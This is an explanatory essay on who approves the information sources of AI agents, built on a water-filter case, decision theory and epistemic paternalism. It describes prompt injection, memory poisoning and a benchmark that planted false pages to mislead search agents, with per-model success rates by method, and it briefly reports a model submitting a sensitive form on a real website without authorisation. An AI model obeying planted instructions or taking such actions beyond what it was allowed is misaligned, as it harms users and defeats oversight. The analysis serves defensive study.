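# Who should approve the information sources an autonomous agent learns from

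## What does it mean to approve an agent's sources?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, choosing for itself what to search for, read and do. A source is anyone or anything that information comes from, such as a website, a news outlet, a database or a person. Approving a source means letting an agent learn from it. Somebody always makes that decision, even if only by leaving a setting at its default. Often several parties each make part of it without consulting one another.

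*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), describes agents as software that plans, decides and acts across many steps "with minimal human supervision". An agent might book a trip or fix code, for example, while an ordinary chatbot would only answer questions about it. The difference is one of degree. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert's account of a 2025 symposium at Oxford, describes a spectrum with a thermostat at the low end and a self-driving car far along it. A system is further along if it is more independent, has larger effects, pursues harder goals or handles a wider range of tasks.

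*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) adopts a textbook definition of an agent as something that acts on its environment to achieve goals, based on its beliefs about that environment. This definition is the most useful one for the question of sources because it implies that when an agent's beliefs change, its actions change too, even if its goals stay the same. Philosophers dispute whether software has beliefs in the human sense. Marchal and colleagues leave the dispute open, arguing that what matters for ethics and safety is how such systems affect people and other agents. Here, "belief" means information that the agent treats as true when it chooses what to do.

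A text can shape those beliefs through training or retrieval. In training, the developer adjusts the numbers inside a language model (its parameters) to fit a vast body of text, and the model carries what it learns into every later task. Retrieval means fetching outside text and adding it to the model's input before it answers. Retrieved text normally affects the model only while it remains in the input, unless the agent writes something down.

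### The water-filter case

Suppose a county health office runs an agent that answers questions from staff, drafts public advice and prepares purchase orders. A member of staff asks it which home water filter removes lead. The agent searches and finds five things:

- a government page on lead in drinking water, sound on the health effects but several years old;
- a certification database, which lists filter models and the contaminants that each one removed in laboratory tests;
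- the website of a company that makes filters, here called Brand X;
- a forum thread in which residents compare filters;
- a page with the look of an independent review, which a marketer wrote to promote Brand X.

According to the promotional page, the Brand X filter removes lead. The database lists a passed test for chlorine taste but no certification for lead.

An approver is a person, organisation or system with the power to admit or exclude a source, such as the promotional page or the database. There are at least seven candidates, including the developer that built the model, the county office that deployed the agent, and the member of staff who uses it. A rating body might score websites for accuracy. The publishers of the five pages can open or close them to AI systems, and a state can make rules for any of these parties. The agent itself also picks which results to open and which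 to rely on. A gatekeeper, more broadly, is anyone whose choices shape what the agent can read, even if nobody appointed them to approve sources. One example is a search company that ranks the promotional page first. How much each party can do depends on where the information gets in.

### Training text

An agent's earliest source is the text on which the developer trains its model. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that text came to more than ten trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It came from the company's own crawler (a program that collects web pages), a public archive called Common Crawl, partner organisations, people using products such as ChatGPT, and other AI models that generated text for the purpose. Anthropic's *Model training notice* describes a similar base of freely accessible web pages, along with datasets that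 the company buys or that others make openly available.

Developers use filters to select training data because ten trillion tokens are too many to approve page by page. OpenAI reports in general terms that it filtered for quality and safety. It names the kinds of site that mattered most, such as research repositories and government resources, but not the sites themselves, so an outsider cannot tell whether a given page about water filters was included.

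Publishers can use a file named robots.txt to tell crawlers not to collect their content, and both companies state that their training crawlers follow these instructions. Since 30 October 2026, Anthropic has also honoured a general "no AI training" signal, so publishers don't have to name its crawler. ChatGPT users can opt out of having their conversations used for training.

Governments also play a small part in this. European Union law requires a published summary of training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* sets the format. The law's stated purpose is to help parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, enforce their rights. In the United States, the Trade Representative's office keeps a list of markets notorious for piracy, which OpenAI uses as a signal when deciding which websites to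 exclude. Used this way, the list works much like a blocklist, which bars an agent from certain sources and permits all others.

These outside controls mostly protect rights in the text and do little to ensure it is true. A false page about water filters passes all of them if it infringes no copyright and the site's owner allows crawlers, so only the developer's own quality filter could exclude it.

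### Practice environments

A model meant to work as an agent usually goes through reinforcement learning after it has learned from text. It attempts tasks many times in a practice environment, a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The model can pick up facts this way, but it mainly picks up habits of reading. For example, it learns to stop at the first search result if the scoring rewards a quick answer from that result, or to look for certificates if the scoring rewards looking up the certificate.

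The people who build the environment approve the sources here. They include the developer and whoever supplies the tasks, pages and scoring. OpenAI states in its training summary that it and its vendors create data to improve its models on many kinds of task, and that experienced professionals helped produce examples of real office work. Publishers and users have much less say, since they seldom know what a practice environment contains.

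The developer also decides whether an agent trains with access to the live internet. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI's most advanced models now train with a stored version of the web. The company made the change for security reasons, not because of concerns about the pages' accuracy.

### Search during a task

When the county's agent looks for filters, it learns from pages that perhaps nobody considered in advance. The power to approve sources is easiest to see in this case because it takes the form of settings.

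Open web access is permission to search and read any public page that the agent's tools can reach. According to *Web search*, OpenAI's guide for people who build agents on its models, a builder grants this access by adding the search tool without specifying anything else. The builder can instead supply an allowlist, a list of the only sources the agent may use, which OpenAI limits to 100 domain names. If the builder leaves the tool out, built-in search is off, and a user cannot turn it on by asking for a search.

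Another setting restricts the agent to a cached web, a stored copy of web pages that it searches instead of the live internet. According to OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, some organisations' administrators assign staff to a restricted role, while in other cases OpenAI configures the whole workspace. Some regulated customers have the setting on by default. A page may be missing from the copy because its owner blocks crawlers, it requires a login or few people visit it, and OpenAI does not promise to refresh any page by a particular time. A certificate that a laboratory withdrew last week could therefore still appear valid. If a page is missing, OpenAI suggests that the user paste in its text or upload it. A member of staff who pastes in the Brand X review has approved it as a source, probably without thinking of it as approval.

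Publishers' power at this point varies by AI company. Anthropic uses separate robots to collect training data, build its search index and fetch pages to answer users' questions, and a site owner can block each one. OpenAI also separates its crawlers, but warns that robots.txt rules "may not apply" when ChatGPT visits a page at a user's request. Site owners use this power for their own reasons, and the result may be perverse. A certification body that sells access to its data has a motive to block agents, while the marketer behind the promotional page wants every agent to read it.

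### Notes kept between tasks

Many agents keep a memory of notes that they can consult in later tasks. Suppose the agent reads the promotional page and records "Brand X removes lead". A month later, another member of staff asks for a leaflet for schools. The agent finds the note, so it doesn't need to search. An allowlist that the office introduced in the meantime doesn't block the claim, because the agent read the page before the list existed.

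The agent is usually the main approver here, because it decides what to write down. The developer designs the memory, and the deploying organisation or the user may be able to inspect and delete notes. But they need to know which notes are bad, and a note without a recorded source doesn't show where it came from.

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes a provenance graph as a remedy, a network of evidence and claims that records what each claim depends on. It separates four questions: whether the item is part of the agent's current record, whether the named author produced it, whether the evidence behind it meets the standard for asserting it, and whether the agent observed it, took it from someone's report, or merely supposed it. A claim's presence in the record does not establish that it was ever true or that it still is. Under this scheme, the agent would store "a review page, read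 on 3 March, states that Brand X removes lead", and the source would stay open to challenge.

### Why this is a problem of oversight

Supervision of agents tends to focus on what they do. The county's agent prepares an order for 400 Brand X filters for homes with lead pipes. A manager checks that the price is fair, the supplier is genuine, the budget covers the order, and buying filters for those homes is a sensible thing for a health office to do. Her checks are sound and she approves the order, but the filters will not remove the lead. The order was reasonable given the agent's belief that they would, but nobody checked whether that belief was true.

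Memory widens the gap because it can delay the effects of what an agent reads. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) considers deliberate attacks, in which an agent saves false content it finds while browsing and acts on it in a later session. Nothing looks unusual when the content enters memory.

The manager could ask for the evidence and read it, and for a large order she should. But an agent may read dozens of pages for one answer, and checking them every time would remove much of the benefit of having an agent. Simon and colleagues report that participants at the Oxford symposium observed that rigid insistence on a human in the loop often defeats the purpose of the system, but also that risk tends to grow with autonomy. Marchal and colleagues expect review to become harder as agents take over more of the work of producing knowledge, and they warn of "diminished epistemic oversight", in which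 critical human review of that work declines.

Supervising an agent by approving its sources takes less effort, because one decision in advance covers many later readings, but it is also less precise. The manager who approves the government page, which is several years old, has not approved each sentence on it. When a single action has high stakes, checking the particular claim against the certification database is more useful than any decision about sources.

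### Two aims that are easy to confuse

People restrict an agent's web access to keep bad information from it or to stop it from acting on outside systems, for instance by sending out private data or entering a server without authorization. They confuse these two purposes because cutting off the live internet seems to serve both.

OpenAI moved to a stored copy of the web in training as part of its effort to stop agents from acting outside their environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company contains its models in sandboxed environments, or sealed-off computer systems, during research. A stored copy does little for accuracy, because it preserves a promotional page as faithfully as a government one. OpenAI warns its ChatGPT customers that cached pages can still contain inaccurate information or malicious instructions.

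An agent that reads only excellent sources can still do harm if it can act on them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a case in which Claude, the company's model, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, a mistake unrelated to the website's accuracy.

Some products already control reading and acting separately. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets users allow web search without giving network access to the commands the agent runs. The separation is incomplete because a page can contain text written to look like an instruction to the agent, so reading it can trigger an action. This is called prompt injection. Searching a cache reduces exposure to such text from live pages, but OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted.

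This distinction determines what the county office should buy. If it fears that residents' blood-test results might leak, it should limit what the agent can send out, and ranking health websites by accuracy will not help. If it fears recommending the wrong filter, a cached web will barely help, and it needs a way to tell good sources from bad.

### Reliability and calibrated trust

A source's reliability is how often its claims on a given kind of question are true. The Brand X website, for example, is probably an excellent guide to the size of its cartridges but a poor one to how its filters compare with a rival's. The government page may be right about what lead does to children but out of date on which models are for sale.

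Calibrated trust means relying on each source as much as its actual reliability warrants. Suppose the database is right 98 times in 100 about whether a filter removes lead, and the forum is right 60 times in 100. An agent that reads "this filter removes lead", and has nothing else to go on, should be 98 per cent confident if the statement came from the database and 60 per cent confident if it came from the forum. It would trust the forum too much if it were 90 per cent confident in the forum's statement, and would trust the database too little if it were only 60 per cent confident in the database's. Too little trust can lead to a false rejection, which means refusing a sound source or claim, and a household may then go without a filter that works.

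Agreement between sources adds evidence only if they are independent, meaning that they do not copy one another or share an origin. Suppose two sources are each right 80 per cent of the time, err equally often in either direction, and both state that a filter works. If they are independent and the odds start even, each source multiplies the odds by four, giving 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94 per cent. If one copied the other, the probability is only 80 per cent. The promotional page and the Brand X website agree perfectly, but the agent should learn almost nothing from their agreement.

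A list of sources can only include or exclude each source, so it can't express calibrated trust, which comes in degrees. Removing the forum gives it no weight, although by these figures it deserves a little.

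## When is it rational to keep information from an agent?

Removing the residents' forum discards a little evidence about water filters, and decision theory has a general argument against discarding evidence. An agent that learns correctly from free information can expect to do at least as well with it as without it. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967). Anyone who wants to withhold information from an agent to help it succeed must therefore show that one of Good's assumptions fails.

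### Good's theorem

Good was answering an old puzzle about probability. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts a version that the Polish logician Hosiasson published in 1931. A card drawn from a full pack lies face down, so the probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3 in 13. Then you notice a mark on its back, and only one in five of the marked cards is one of these. Each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, and it is hard to explain why everybody would rather bet using the second.

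Good's answer is that the second figure leads to better decisions. Suppose an agent must choose one act *a* from several. The payoff u(a,h) depends on which hypothesis *h* is true, and the agent gives each hypothesis a probability P(h). It can choose now, or it can first make a free observation with possible outcomes *e* and then choose. Good proved that

Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ Σₕ P(h | e) u(a,h) ≥ maxₐ Σₕ P(h) u(a,h)

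The left side is the agent's expected payoff if it looks first and then picks the best act given what it finds. The right side is its expected payoff if it picks the best act now.

To prove the theorem, let g(a,e) stand for Σₕ P(h and e) u(a,h). Since P(e) · P(h | e) equals P(h and e), the left side equals Σₑ maxₐ g(a,e). Adding P(h and e) over all the outcomes gives P(h), so the right side equals maxₐ Σₑ g(a,e). Let a* be the best act without looking. For each outcome e, the best act given e does at least as well as a*, so maxₐ g(a,e) ≥ g(a*,e). Adding these inequalities over all the outcomes gives the theorem. An agent that has looked can still do what it would have done anyway, so it changes its act only when another seems better. The two sides are equal only when a single act is best for every outcome.

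The proof requires that looking uses no resources and changes only the agent's beliefs, not the payoffs or the facts. The agent must also maximise its expected payoff, replace P(h) with P(h | e) when it learns *e*, and know beforehand that it will do both. The probabilities on both sides of the comparison are the agent's own, so the theorem describes only what the agent expects to gain, and an agent with bad probabilities can be wrong about that.

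Others found the result before Good. Torsell says that Frank Ramsey had proved something similar in an unpublished note, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms found in an archive in 1986, and that Hosiasson and the statistician Leonard Savage had each published versions. Good added a point that matters for agents with memory. He treated the evidence a person already holds as a kind of record, and consulting that record as one more observation, so the same argument favours rereading old notes, "provided that the cost is negligible".

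### The same source, trusted rightly and wrongly

Suppose an agent must judge 100 claims, of which 60 are true and 40 false, and scores 1 point for each claim it judges correctly. If it knows only these proportions, it should judge every claim true, and it will be right 60 times.

Suppose the agent now consults a source that is right 80 per cent of the time, on true and false claims alike. The source answers "true" for 48 of the 60 true claims and 8 of the 40 false ones, and "false" for the other 12 true claims and 32 false ones. Of the 44 claims it calls false, 32 are false, so the agent should change its judgment when it gets that answer. The agent is then right on 48 + 32 = 80 claims. The source misleads it on 12 true claims that it would have judged correctly on its own, but corrects 32 mistakes. Good's theorem concerns what an agent can expect on balance before it reads, so it does not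 guarantee that a particular page will not mislead the agent.

Suppose instead that the source is right only half the time, but the agent still believes the figure is 80 per cent. The agent follows the source and is right 50 times in 100, ten fewer than if it had read nothing. An agent that knew the source's true accuracy would have ignored it and been right 60 times.

| Source's actual reliability | Reliability the agent assumes | What the agent does | Claims judged rightly |
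|---|---|---|---|
| No source | – | Judges every claim true | 60 of 100 |
| 80% | 80% | Follows the source | 80 of 100 |
| 50% | 80% | Follows the source | 50 of 100 |
| 50% | 50% | Ignores the source | 60 of 100 |
| 80% | 50% | Ignores the source | 60 of 100 |

A bad source is therefore harmless to a calibrated agent. It can even be useful: a source that is wrong 80 per cent of the time is worth as much as one that is right 80 per cent of the time, because the agent can believe the opposite. In this example the harm comes entirely from the gap between 50 and 80. (How large such gaps are in real language models is a matter for measurement, which comes later.)

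The agent that overrates the source cannot discover the problem by applying Good's theorem. It expects to score 80 by its own probabilities, so it will always choose to read the source. Only someone with a better estimate of the source's reliability can have good reason to withhold it. But an approver's estimate can be wrong too. If an approver wrongly rejects an 80 per cent source as no better than a coin toss, a well-calibrated agent gets 20 fewer answers right in every 100.

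Even a gullible agent may be right more often with access to every source than with none. Suppose an agent believes that each of its trusted sources is right 80 per cent of the time, but this is true of only half of them, and the rest are right 50 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the agent would be right 60 per cent of the time without any of them. If it reads them all, it is right 65 per cent of the time on average. A total ban improves accuracy only when fewer than a third of the trusted sources are good. If an approver could remove only the bad sources, the agent would be right 70 per cent of the time, so most of the case for restriction depends on the approver's ability to tell the sources apart.

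### Reading that costs something, or that does more than inform

Reading takes time and money, and it fills the limited space in a model's input. In the example above, a source that is right 80 per cent of the time adds 0.2 to the expected score on each claim, so it is not worth consulting if the resources it uses are worth more than that. This would ordinarily be a reason for the agent itself to stop reading, not for anyone else to stop it.

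The effort of reading can also give an outsider a reason to withhold information. *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Lester, Persico and Visschers, 2008) models jurors who find evidence tiring to process. A judge in this model can make the verdict more accurate by excluding relevant evidence, because the jurors then turn to more informative evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a juror starts at even odds and can study either an easy exhibit, which would make her right 75 per cent of the time, or a hard one, which would make her right 95 per cent of the time. If she values the effort at 0.05 for the easy exhibit and 0.30 for the hard one, and subtracts it from her chance of being right, the easy exhibit is worth 0.70 to her and the hard one 0.65, so she picks the easy one. If the judge excludes it, she studies the hard exhibit, because 0.65 still beats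 guessing at 0.50, and her accuracy rises from 75 to 95 per cent. This leaves her slightly worse off and the defendant much better off. An agent whose training rewarded quick answers is in much the same position, so hiding the convenient summary may lead it to read the laboratory certificate.

Good's theorem also fails where reading changes something besides beliefs. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as a general statement, then examines what the proof presupposes. For example, an agent offered a prize for answering a question without looking anything up loses the prize by looking. Defenders of the theorem usually reply that learning carries a hidden penalty in such cases, which is fair, but the practical advice stays the same.

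For software agents, the important case is prompt injection. If an agent obeys a hidden instruction on a page to order 400 filters, the instruction has bypassed the agent's estimate of whether the filters remove lead rather than changing it. This can happen even when every factual claim on the page is true, so a high accuracy score doesn't protect the agent. An approver therefore has grounds to exclude the page even if the agent's trust in sources is perfectly calibrated.

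The theorem also doesn't fully apply to an approver's decision because its payoffs are the agent's. Someone whose aims differ from the agent's may gain by withholding information or by choosing what the agent learns.

### How a selector can steer a perfect reasoner

Good's proof holds regardless of who designed the observation. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show how much a designer can gain from designing it, even when the observer makes no errors and knows exactly what the designer is doing.

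Their main example is a trial. A judge must convict or acquit, and she scores 1 for a just decision and 0 for an unjust one. The prosecutor scores 1 for a conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially believe there is a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witness. The law obliges him to report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

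With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since guilt is less likely than innocence. With an investigation that always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor's best design for the investigation returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and, with probability 3/7, for an innocent one. Of 100 defendants, the 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones get a "guilty" result, so a defendant with that result is guilty with probability exactly one half. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts when the odds are even, so she convicts 60 per cent of defendants even though she knows that 70 per cent are innocent. If the investigation cleared innocent defendants very slightly more often, she would have a positive reason to convict on a "guilty" result.

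She has reasoned correctly throughout. Bayes's rule requires only that her possible beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the belief she started with, and they do: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor can arrange those beliefs as he likes within that limit, so he raises her belief just enough for her to convict, as often as the limit allows.

Good's theorem still holds here. If the judge ignores the report and acquits everyone, she is right in 70 cases out of 100. If she reads it, she convicts 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is again right in 70. By her own measure, the report leaves her no better or worse off, although a full investigation would have made her right every time. With the report, her 30 errors are convictions of innocent people instead of acquittals of guilty ones.

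Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that, in general, a designer can gain if the reader would not already do what he wants, some information would move her towards it, and small changes in her beliefs would not change her action. The last condition nearly always holds when she has a limited set of options, such as an agent choosing between a few products has.

Their strongest assumption is that the designer cannot hide or distort a result once he has it. They argue that real institutions often come close to this. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, drug companies must register trials before they enrol patients, and a rating agency commits to a scoring procedure for hospitals before it knows the scores. A designer who cannot make such a commitment gains at most what he gains in their model, provided the reader understands how he selected the evidence.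 If the judge mistook the prosecutor's report for a neutral one, the prosecutor could exceed that limit by reporting "guilty" for every defendant.

The same arithmetic applies to an approver. Suppose 30 filters in 100 remove lead, and an approver paid by the manufacturers admits only one laboratory, whose lenient test passes those 30 and 30 others. An agent that recommends any filter with at least an even chance of working will recommend all 60, including the 30 that don't remove lead, even though every report it reads accurately states the test result. Reading fewer reports would not help the agent, just as it does not help the judge. The agent needs results from a stricter laboratory, which the approver has excluded.

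### Goldman's case for epistemic paternalism

A judge also keeps evidence out of court, but for better reasons. The philosopher Alvin Goldman used this power as his main example in "Epistemic Paternalism: Communication Control in Law and Society" (1991), the paper that began the philosophical debate. Paternalism means limiting people's freedom for their own good, as a seat-belt law does. Epistemic paternalism aims to improve what they believe.

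Goldman begins with a norm very close to Good's. From a purely epistemic point of view, someone who controls the evidence another person will use to settle a question should hand over everything relevant that he can supply at negligible cost. Courts deliberately break this norm. Joshi's *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* notes that judges may keep hearsay, past crimes and testimony about a defendant's character from the jury. Pritchard's *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* (2013) quotes Goldman's explanation that the rules protect jurors from their own "folly". Jurors would treat an old conviction as strong evidence of a new crime when it may be weak, just as an agent might trust a coin-toss source at 80 per cent.

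Withholding evidence is paternalism, according to Joly Chock and Matheson's summary in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, because a "communication controller" substitutes his own judgment for the audience's in order to improve what the audience believes. Goldman finds the practice well beyond the courts. Jackson's *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?* lists Goldman's other cases, including health classes that do not give drug dealers equal time, rules against deceptive advertising, and editors' choices about what counts as news. Goldman judges them all by veritism, the view that having true beliefs and avoiding false ones is all that ultimately matters epistemically. By this standard, a practice of withholding evidence is good if it leaves people with more true beliefs and fewer false ones.

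He defended control only within limits. Bernal and Axtell (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, report that he made its legitimacy depend on the power of whoever exercises it, on how much they control, and on citizens' rights. He also pointed out that the jury case is unusual because the restriction mainly benefits the defendant, while the jurors merely put up with it. A county office that restricts its agent's reading is in a similar position, since the main beneficiaries are the residents who drink the water.

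### Objections and replies

The oldest worry is about autonomy, the freedom to make up one's own mind. Goldman was arguing partly against Thomas Scanlon, who in 1972 doubted for this reason that anyone should protect people from false beliefs by controlling what they hear. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, whose 2013 book is the fullest defence of epistemic paternalism, replies that such practices are meant to make informed belief easier, and that a rule of evidence has little in common with the suppression of dissent. Bernal and Axtell add that Scanlon was mostly concerned with governments silencing citizens. The reply works better for jurors, who know that rules of evidence exist, than for people who don't know that anything is missing. When the agent is software, the autonomy at stake belongs mainly to the people who depend on it, such as the county's staff, who cannot weigh a page that their agent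 never saw.

Bullock's *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good* poses a dilemma about why better beliefs matter enough to justify interference. If they matter because they improve people's lives, then epistemic paternalism is only ordinary paternalism, and it must allow for cases where false beliefs improve people's lives more. She mentions American officials who exaggerated the dangers of drugs, and doctors whose placebos work only if the patient is deceived. If better beliefs matter for their own sake, she argues, it is implausible that they could ever justify interfering with a competent adult. Patrick Bondy, in the collection that Bernal and Axtell edited, accepts the first option and regards epistemic paternalism as the part of ordinary paternalism that works by improving beliefs, for the sake of the other goods that follow. That seems right for a health office, which wants true beliefs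 about filters so that children do not drink lead. But it does not guarantee that a paternalist approver will always favour the truth.

Jackson doubts that pure cases are common. A judge who excludes evidence mostly wants to convict the guilty and free the innocent, and if false beliefs served that end better, he would probably stop caring whether the jury's beliefs were accurate. Ahlstrom-Vij tries to address this by requiring that the epistemic and non-epistemic reasons for an interference agree, and he also puts the burden of proof on whoever interferes. Anyone who thinks of approval as a list should take seriously Jackson's further point that a controller can change beliefs without withholding anything, by adding unwanted information, stressing one consideration over another, or changing the order in which people meet the evidence.

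Whether true belief is the right target is disputed. Pritchard grants for the sake of argument that it may be the only fundamental epistemic good, but argues that a paternalist should still care about knowledge, which may be worth more in other ways. He cites the suggestion in Plato's *Meno* that knowledge is more useful than mere true belief because it is "tethered" to the facts. For example, an agent that believes a filter works because it has never seen the criticism may drop the belief when it first meets a critic, while one that has read the criticism and the laboratory's answer has a reason to keep it.

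Joshi makes the most practical objection, which is also among the newest. He sets autonomy aside and argues that withholding evidence on one question can damage beliefs about another, which he calls an epistemic spillover. He illustrates this with characters from a murder-mystery game. Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green, who had discovered Wadsworth's insurance fraud, and he wants to convince Peacock. He has also heard that somebody saw Scarlett, Green's former wife, leaving the house that evening. He keeps this back because Peacock knows about the bitter divorce and would give the sighting too much weight. Peacock comes to believe, correctly, that Wadsworth did it. But Mustard is unaware that Peacock also knows that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts. If he had mentioned the sighting, Peacock would have worked out that Scarlett was in on the fraud.

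Joshi concludes that a paternalist needs to know the right answer and also have a good grasp of everything else the other person believes, which she will seldom have. The difficulty grows with the range of questions that one exclusion affects. A judge who keeps evidence from a jury knows the single case it will decide. A county that bars its agent from the residents' forum because the forum is a poor source on filters also bars it from the first reports of brown water on a particular street. An approver of software has one advantage over Mustard, since she can run the agent with and without the source on many questions and compare the answers.

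Joshi counts only some selection as interference. A summary of a large body of research has to leave most of it out, which is acceptable as long as the summary represents the evidence fairly and the rest remains available. This standard would rule out the lenient laboratory in the filter example but permit a short list of good sources, provided the agent or its user could go beyond the list when a question required it.

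Philosophers had done little work on who should hold the power to withhold information, as Croce notes in *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority*. In *A Puzzle of Epistemic Paternalism*, Aird (2022) considers censorship and no-platforming as remedies for false beliefs about Covid-19, and finds that those able to impose them, such as governments, corporations and social media companies, seem the least suited to having such control. Aird calls the policy "a sword without a hilt". Bernal and Axtell's collection includes both a defence of Facebook's measures against fake news, by Clinton Castro, Adam Pham and Alan Rubel, and Lee Basham's warning that governments use crises to justify controlling what the public knows. The courtroom examples suggest that nobody with a stake in the outcome should control all the evidence. Goldman's judge, who decides what the jury may hear, has no stake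 in the verdict. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor does have a stake, but in a real trial could not stop the defence from calling witnesses. This safeguard may be missing on the web, where a single company can rank the pages, sell the advertising and supply the agent.

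## What do search agents do with misleading pages?

A perfectly calibrated agent could read the Brand X review and be no worse off. In 2026, two groups of researchers planted false pages in search results to test how close real agents come to this. Their findings seem to conflict. In one test the best model never recommended a planted product, while in the other a single false article cut the best model's accuracy from 65 to 18 per cent.

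### False recommendations among real search results

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called SearchGEO. It has 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. Most are the kind people ask before buying something or hiring someone, and one is about supplements for type 2 diabetes. For each question, the researchers invented a product or service, had a language model write pages recommending it, edited those pages by hand, and placed them among real, saved Google results. The agent's first search always returned the false pages, but a sufficiently different later search returned clean results from the live web.

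Each of 13 models faced every question seven times, once with clean results and once under each of six manipulations:

- hidden text that instructs the agent to recommend the product;
- text hidden in the same way that offers false evidence for the product;
- a search-result summary that praises the product, although the page itself never mentions it;
- one page that looks like the work of an institution or expert;
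- three pages of different types that each recommend the product without mentioning one another;
- three pages linked by citations, starting from an apparent authority.

That makes 308 cases per model, of which 264 were manipulated. A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, decided whether each answer endorsed the invented product. A recommendation counted as an endorsement even if the answer also told the user to consult a professional. No model endorsed any of the products when the results were clean, so the planted pages caused the endorsements.

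| Model | All manipulated cases | One apparent authority | Three pages that agree | Three pages linked by citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
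| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 13.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters most, but their figures show that the method of manipulation matters about as much. The average success rate ranges from 0.3 per cent for hidden instructions to 37.2 per cent for the citation chain. Success also varies by subject. Averaged over all models and methods, agents endorsed the product in about 5 per cent of finance cases, 7 per cent of health cases, 19 per cent of law cases and 22 per cent of consumer technology cases.

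An organisation that picks a model, perhaps on price, is therefore partly deciding which claims its agent will accept. Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheaper of the two Anthropic models, endorsed the product in 12.5 per cent of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Chen and colleagues warn that customers who choose a cheaper model can get a less safe one without noticing. The pattern is less consistent among Google's models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was misled in 18 cases that Gemini 3 Flash got right, although Flash was misled more often overall.

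These percentages measure what happens once a false page has reached the results, not how often one gets there. The perfect score doesn't show that a model never fails, since one that failed once in 100 independent cases would still get through all 264 without a failure about 7 per cent of the time. An answer can also drift towards the planted claim without endorsing it. The researchers had the judge rate, from 0 to 1, how far each answer had drifted from a reference answer towards the claim. Among answers that did not endorse the claim when tested with the citation chain, 15 per cent scored at least 0.3 higher than the same model's answer to the same question with clean results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had eight drifts of that size across all the methods.

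### Why distinct sources persuade more than repetition

To find out what made the false pages work, Chen and colleagues varied the number and position of the pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash. Three copies of the same institutional page produced about the same endorsement rate as one. When the pages appeared to come from different sources, the rate rose from 39 per cent with one page to 55 per cent with two and 77 per cent with three. Moving three agreeing pages from the top of the results to the middle or the bottom made no statistically significant difference.

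The model correctly gives a copy no extra weight, but it wrongly treats different websites, authors and formats as a sign that pages are independent. If one marketer wrote all three pages, an agent may not be able to tell from the text and may need outside information, such as who owns the sites.

The citation chain's success is more surprising, because a reader who follows the citations can see that the review and the forum thread both rest on one study. Yet each of the ten models not made by Google endorsed the product at least as often with the chain as with three pages that merely agreed. Chen and colleagues suggest that most models recommend an unfamiliar product only if some authority backs it, and the chain provides one.

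Hidden instructions, which security teams worry about most, rarely worked. On Gemini 3 Flash, they succeeded in 2.3 per cent of cases, while false evidence hidden in the same places succeeded in 18.2 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to safety training that teaches models to recognise and refuse instructions from web pages. Planted evidence contains no instruction that the model could refuse, and leaves it to draw the false conclusion itself, as the Brand X review would.

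### What a defensive prompt changed

The easiest remedy is to warn the agent. Chen and colleagues gave three of the weaker models a prompt based on guidance from OWASP, a group that publishes software security advice. The prompt ranked types of evidence in five tiers and instructed the agent to require two or three independent sources before accepting a claim and to treat everything it retrieved as potentially hostile.

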